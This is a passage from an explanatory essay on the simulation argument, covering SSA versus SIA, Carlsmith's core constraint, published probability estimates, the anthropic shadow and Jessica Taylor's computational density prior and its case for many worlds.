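The disagreement depends partly on the choice between SSA and SIA. Take the earlier coin toss, which creates one non-sim on heads and one non-sim with nine sims on tails. Under SIA, someone who learned that she was the non-sim would think heads and tails equally likely. The expected ratio of sims to non-sims would then be 4.5, which equals her odds of being a sim before she learned this. Under SSA, she would give tails a probability of only 1/11, because only one in ten people in the tails world is a non-sim. Both the expected ratio and the odds are then 9/11. Carlsmith's way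 of avoiding Thomas's premise resembles the SSA calculation, since it makes a sim-filled world very unlikely once you assume that you are not a sim. This is awkward for him because he defends SIA, which makes the premise much harder to avoid.

Thomas also rejects the common view that discovering simulations in our world would make it more likely that we are sims. Suppose that the real world runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more. Of the 10,100 simulated worlds, 99% contain no simulations, while the real one does. If you started with odds of 10,100 to 1 that your world was simulated, finding simulations inside it would reduce those odds to 100 to 1. Bostrom's contrary claim is therefore right only if the discovery raises our estimate of how many sims exist by enough to outweigh this effect.

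### Whether important people should worry more

Some people think that anyone with an unusually interesting life has extra reason to suspect a simulation, because simulators would choose interesting subjects. Carlsmith tests this by comparing Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose that, unless something prevents it (a "sim blocker"), our descendants will run a million complete simulations of our era, plus a million simulations of Trump alone for each complete one. Without a sim blocker, there would be about a trillion simulated Trumps and a million simulated copies of the janitor. Suppose also that both men are 60% confident that a sim blocker exists.

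The core constraint requires both men to give nearly all of the remaining 40% to being sims. Trump can give about 0.4 in a trillion to being real in a world with many sims like him, and the janitor can give about 0.4 in a million. Trump's extra sims therefore make almost no difference to his overall credence that he is a sim.

This depends on there being enough complete simulations to give the janitor reason to worry about being simulated. If simulators made only simulations of celebrities, with unconscious background characters, Trump would have reason to worry and the janitor would not. So fame can matter a great deal, but only for someone who already thinks complete simulations are rare.

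A newer version concerns people who live close to the singularity, the point at which AI is supposed to surpass humans and transform the world. *Our Reality*, an online post, presents our world as a simulation run by an AI to learn what rival AIs might value. This hypothesis would explain why we live just before the singularity and why the people who write and read the post are unusually interested in it. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander also thought it highly probable that we are in a simulation connected with the present situation in AI.

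One critic answered that the second coincidence has an ordinary explanation. The curiosity that draws people to essays about simulation also draws them to work on AI, so readers of such essays are not a random sample of humanity. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the singularity should be near at all. On that point, a commenter on Katja Grace's post *are we so good to simulate* guessed that simulations for science or for trade between AIs make up more than 1/100,000 of everything that exists, and that perhaps half of them are set at roughly our point in history. The commenter said they were very unconfident in this estimate.

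The same critic argued that our world shows no sign of being simulated, and that Bostrom's argument therefore requires future civilisations to run mostly ancestor-simulations. This overstates the requirement, because if there were a million simulations for every real history and only 1% looked real from inside, convincing simulations would still outnumber real histories by 10,000 to one.

### From the constraint to a number

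Core constraint rules out certain combinations of beliefs but does not choose among the rest. Carlsmith shows this with someone who starts out certain that she is not a sim and gives 20% to High ratio. Here are four ways she could repair her credences, in rounded percentages:

| | She is a sim | High ratio is true | Bostrom's computing claims are true | The stars she sees are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
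| Before the repair | 0 | 20 | 99 | 100 |
| Move the 20% to being a sim | 20 | 20 | 99 | 80 |
| Give up High ratio | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Also allow that a sim might be wrong about computing | 36 | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| Keep her old credences for the case where she is not a sim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first repair is close to Bostrom's, and the last is Thomas's. Giving up High ratio seems dogmatic to Carlsmith, as it would be for the scientist to conclude that her button must be broken because otherwise she would probably be a sim. He does not say which repair is right.

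Published figures vary almost as widely. Carlsmith reports that Chalmers puts the probability that we are sims at 25% or more, and suggests that the usual sim blockers do not seem likely enough to bring the figure below about 10%. Bostrom once put it at around 20%, but in his FAQ he is wary of false precision and says only that each of his three alternatives deserves some non-negligible probability. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel puts it between 0.1% and 1%. Schwarz says he is "moderately confident" that he is not in a simulation, although his argument would make it highly improbable that he is.

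Much of this range can come from modest disagreements about sim blockers. Suppose that Core constraint holds, that we are sims only if High ratio is true, and that the four main blockers are independent and equally likely. A 25% credence that we are sims then requires thinking each blocker about 29% likely, a 1% credence requires about 68%, and a 0.1% credence requires about 82%. Someone who doubts that computers can be conscious and that future civilisations will care about simulating us can arrive at a very low figure without objecting to Carlsmith's reasoning. Schwarz also reaches a very low figure, but he does so by rejecting Core constraint and has no firm view about the blockers. To be nearly certain that we are sims, you would have to accept Thomas's premise as well as Core constraint.

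## What Jessica Taylor has written on anthropics and reference

Jessica Taylor says in passing that she does not think we are likely to be sims, in *Homomorphically Encrypted Consciousness and Its Implications* (2025), a post about whether encrypted computer programs could have minds. She adds that it would be presumptuous to reject the idea that we are sims on the ground that computers can't be conscious. If we knew that no digital computer could be conscious, we would also know that our world is not running on one, and she doubts that we know so much about ultimate reality. Her argument is only against certainty, so someone who thinks sims probably can't be conscious could accept it.

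She gives no reason there for thinking the hypothesis is unlikely. She says more in her posts on anthropics about how one might reach such an estimate.

### Survival as evidence

Taylor has written about the "anthropic shadow", the idea that our survival is no evidence about past dangers because we could never have observed our own extinction. On this view, getting through the Cold War is no evidence that nuclear war was unlikely. Taylor thinks people who say this have not worked through the calculation under either of the standard rules, SSA or SIA.

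Taylor imagines a single inhabited planet where a cold war is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 99% chance of causing extinction, or less dangerous, with a 10% chance. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Since the chance of survival is 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, someone living afterwards should put the odds at 90 to 1 that the cold war was the less dangerous kind. SSA and SIA both give this answer, because every world that fits her evidence has two billion people.

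SIA and SSA agree less when populations differ. In the discussion, Taylor and a commenter considered a hundred planets that all face the same level of danger. On average, one survives if the danger is high and 90 survive if it is low. SIA still favors low danger by 90 to 1, but SSA favors it by about 48 to 1 if the reference class contains everyone. If the class contains only people living after nuclear weapons appeared, SSA gives no update, and the anthropic shadow returns. Taylor calls that class an odd choice, but it is consistent with SSA.

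In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas also concludes that the historical record is a reliable guide to such dangers. He grants that, given our survival, the true rate of potentially fatal events was probably higher than the rate we observe. But our survival is also evidence that the rate was low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

The choice of rule matters much more for simulations because they change populations enormously. Near the end of her post, Taylor says that if the average technological civilisation creates many simulations of its past, most observers who seem to live shortly before the singularity are in simulations. This holds immediately under SIA, and it holds under SSA if the universe is large enough that at least one civilisation is sure to create many such simulations.

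To see why size matters, suppose each civilisation has a 1% chance of running 1,000 ancestor-simulations, an average of ten. SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 that you are a sim, however many civilisations there are. If there is only one, SSA gives you about a 1% chance of being a sim, because there is a 99% chance that no sims exist. With millions of civilisations, some will almost certainly run simulations, so SSA also gives odds of about 10 to 1.

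Taylor then considers a practical reason to act as if we were not sims. People who really live before the singularity have some influence over it, and they have more use for money than people in an ancestor-simulation, so it makes sense to bet on being one of them. She is uneasy about this because it seems to make our probabilities depend on how much influence we would have, and she says she is not sure how to resolve the problem. A commenter complained that the argument replaces the aim of doing well for yourself with the aim of improving the world.

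The difficulty seems smaller if we separate bets from beliefs. Someone with a 10% credence that she is real should still prepare for the singularity if her preparations would do a hundred times as much good if she is real as they would if she is simulated. She can do this without raising her credence.

### The computational density prior

SIA has no clear answer when universes are infinite. In the comments on the same post, Taylor suggested that one might instead favour universes with more observers per unit of computation. Taylor made this idea the basis of *A Computational Complexity Argument for Many Worlds* (August 2024), where she calls it a computational density prior. It combines SIA with a speed prior, which favours worlds that take less computation to simulate on some chosen "reference machine":

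weight of a world ∝ observer-moments in it / computation needed to simulate it.

An observer-moment is one brief stretch of one observer's experience. Taylor illustrates the prior by imagining aliens who simulate many universes in parallel. Whenever a universe that takes little computation finishes, they run it again, and they pick observer-moments at random from everything they have run. Suppose one universe takes an hour and contains 100 observer-moments, while another takes ten hours and contains 200. In ten hours the aliens get 1,000 observer-moments from the first and 200 from the second, so a random pick is five times as likely to come from the first. SIA alone would favour the second by two to one.

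Taylor hopes to avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher objection to SIA by combining SIA with a speed prior. A universe a thousand times larger has about a thousand times as many observers but also takes about a thousand times as much computation, so its size gives it no advantage. She thinks combining a speed prior with SSA would go too far the other way, because the prior would penalize large universes for their extra computation and SSA would give them no credit for their extra observers.

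### From the prior to many worlds

Quantum mechanics describes the world by a wave function, which can contain many alternative histories, or "branches". Roughly speaking, the Copenhagen interpretation puts observers in only one branch and the many-worlds interpretation puts them in many. Taylor argues for many, using four assumptions:

1. Quantum computers can solve some problems vastly faster than any ordinary, "classical" computer. Her example is splitting a number into its prime factors. With the classical methods she cites, a billion-bit number would take at least e^1000 steps, or about 10^434, while the time a quantum computer needs grows only as a polynomial in the number of bits.
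2. Our universe really allows such quantum computers, without requiring unreasonable amounts of matter, energy or time.
3. The computational density prior is a good one for anthropic reasoning.
4. We should use a classical reference machine unless a quantum one predicts our observations much better, by a factor of something like a billion. Classical computation is simpler to specify, and a prior should not have the physics of our own universe built into it.

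She then compares four hypotheses, supposing that each branch with observers has 10^15 of them.

| Reference machine | Observers in one branch | Observers in many branches |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 10^15 observers for an enormous amount of computation: unlikely | 10^15 observers per branch for a similar amount: reasonably likely |
| Quantum | 10^15 observers for a modest amount: reasonably likely | 10^15 observers per branch, but the machine must compute every branch, so being quantum is no help: reasonably likely |

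A classical machine has to work through all the branches to simulate a quantum universe, so counting the observers in only one branch wastes nearly all of that work. This eliminates the first hypothesis. The fourth assumption favours the remaining hypothesis that has a classical machine and observers in many branches.

Taylor says she is not confident in the conclusion. Past physical theories have generally turned out not to be completely correct, and it would not surprise her if a superintelligence considered many-worlds false. She expects the third assumption to be the most contentious. She also assumes that the wave function divides into separate branches. This is a real assumption because, as a comment under *Many Worlds Versus Discrete Knowledge* explains, the wave function is more like a fluid, and getting discrete histories out of it takes additional theory.

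One reader asked why the reference machine could not be quantum too. Taylor replied that if we could choose the machine freely, any eccentric theory of physics would look simple relative to a machine designed for it. She added that humans discovered classical computation first, despite living in a quantum world. The reader accepted this as some evidence but would not be shocked if quantum computation turned out to be natural in some deeper sense. That caution seems right, because the order of discovery may only reflect which objects our brains evolved to handle.

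One critic complained that reasoning of this kind, like the doomsday argument, predictably misleads some observers. Taylor answered that all probabilistic reasoning does this, and that she was claiming odds of more than 1,000 to 1, not certainty. The complaint then became that nobody can check these odds by betting on them, an objection that is harder to answer.

The most serious objection seems to be that a fixed total "measure", or weight, may be divided among the branches as they split, so that each split produces thinner branches rather than more reality. If observers in thin branches count for less, a world with many populated branches has no more observers, by weight, than a world with one. Both worlds then score badly on a classical machine, and the argument favours a quantum machine instead. Taylor's conclusion therefore depends on counting the observers in every branch in full.

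### What the prior implies about being a sim

In her post on many worlds, Taylor draws no conclusion about whether we are sims. The following is an inference from her definition, not her own view.

The prior seems to favour worlds full of sims. Suppose a universe takes 10^60 operations to simulate and contains 10^11 real people. If its inhabitants turn a planet into a computer and create 10^15 sims with lives of similar length, it will have about 10,000 times as many observer-moments. But the reference machine was already simulating the planet's matter, so it may not need any more operations. The prior would then favour this universe over the one without sims by about 10,000 to 1, just as SIA would. Extra computation cancels out the extra observers when a universe has more of them because it is larger, but not when it fits more of them into the same matter.

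This depends on how the reference machine works. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay gave the example of the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid. A naive program does about the same amount of computation whatever the pattern, but the HashLife program needs less when patterns repeat, because it reuses earlier results. On a machine that works like HashLife, simulating a planet full of minds could take much more computation than simulating a planet of rock.

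The prior might also favour worlds that contain little besides minds. Simulating 10^10 people at 10^17 operations per second each, the top of Bostrom's range, would take 10^27 operations per second. Allowing as much again for scenery doubles that to 2 × 10^27. If computing the planet's physics in full took 10^40 operations per second, a made-up and probably low figure, the version with only minds and scenery would have five trillion times the density.

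That advantage matters less if the prior also penalises complexity. One common rule halves a world's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so 43 extra bits would cancel the advantage. A program that fakes a consistent world may well need many more, because it has to specify the surroundings that simple physical laws would otherwise generate.

Under Carlsmith's essay, another commenter proposed a general rule that illusions take less computation, so anyone who observes something rare or hard to compute should suspect an illusion. If you see a nuclear explosion, for instance, you are probably watching a film or dreaming. Someone replied that things aren't automatically likelier because they take less computation. That is correct, and the rule needs a speed prior, which assumes that they are likelier. Taylor's rough case for such a prior is that a big universe runs many computations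 and repeats the less demanding ones more often. But a civilisation may choose simulations for what it can learn from them, and the most useful ones need not be the least demanding. The explosion example doesn't settle the matter either, because we expect a film simply from knowing that most explosions people see are on film.

Simulations that use little computation also complicate the argument for many worlds. All four of Taylor's hypotheses include real quantum computation, so she never compares them with a classical simulation that fakes quantum effects without doing the full computation. Large quantum computers would help test that possibility. If one factored enormous numbers that nobody had constructed from known primes, anyone could check the answers by multiplication, and a classical simulator could not produce them efficiently.

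A commenter on *Homomorphically Encrypted Consciousness and Its Implications* asked whether Taylor's speed prior predicts that we will never build a quantum computer so large that simulating it takes most of the computation needed to simulate us. She said no, but added that it was complicated and referred to her earlier post on quantum mechanics.

### Talking about the simulators

The post on encrypted minds distinguishes physics, meaning whatever could in principle be discovered from inside our universe, from reality as a whole. Whether our universe runs on a computer may be a fact about reality but not about physics. This raises the question of whether people inside a simulation can refer to what lies outside it.

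In an earlier essay, Taylor argued that it makes no sense to believe in things that nobody can refer to. Critics of her views on physicalism had objected that limits on what we can refer to are not limits on what exists. She replied that the phrase "un-referenceable entities" is itself a reference, so it is self-contradictory to say that such things exist. Taylor allows that much may lie beyond our present concepts. People before modern science had no concept of quantum entanglement, but they could still have referred to it vaguely, as one of the things people would discover in 500 years.

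A commenter raised the real numbers as a counterexample. There are uncountably many of them but only countably many possible names, so almost none of them can have its own name. Taylor answered that we can still refer to the real numbers as a group, and that formal set theory cannot define which numbers are definable within it. Others said more directly that we can refer to a class without being able to refer to each member. This seems to be the best reply to her, because "there are things I cannot single out" is not contradictory, even though "this particular thing is one I cannot single out" is.

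A later reply on LessWrong applied a similar distinction to simulations, using the example of an AI human and an AI dog in a closed computer system, with a programmer and a manager watching from outside. The AI human can refer to the dog by seeing it, but it can't refer to the programmer this way. It can still imagine a world in which a programmer runs a system containing someone like itself, and the manager would recognise the imagined programmer as standing for the real one. The author calls this "reference by analogy" and thinks the supposed paradox comes from using one word for several kinds of reference.

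A commenter defended Taylor's argument, saying that it holds once we fix a single meaning of "refer". But the commenter thought that "our universe's simulators" still passes the test for reference, because it describes something that causes our sensory inputs.

Another commenter treated the question as one about probability. "The simulator has green hair" is true or false only in possible worlds with exactly one simulator. Someone who gives those worlds a credence of almost 1 will feel that she is talking about a definite person, while someone who gives them 10% will not. On this account, the simulation hypothesis is meaningful even if we don't know who the simulators are or whether there are any, because we can still assign a credence to the claim that somebody is simulating us.
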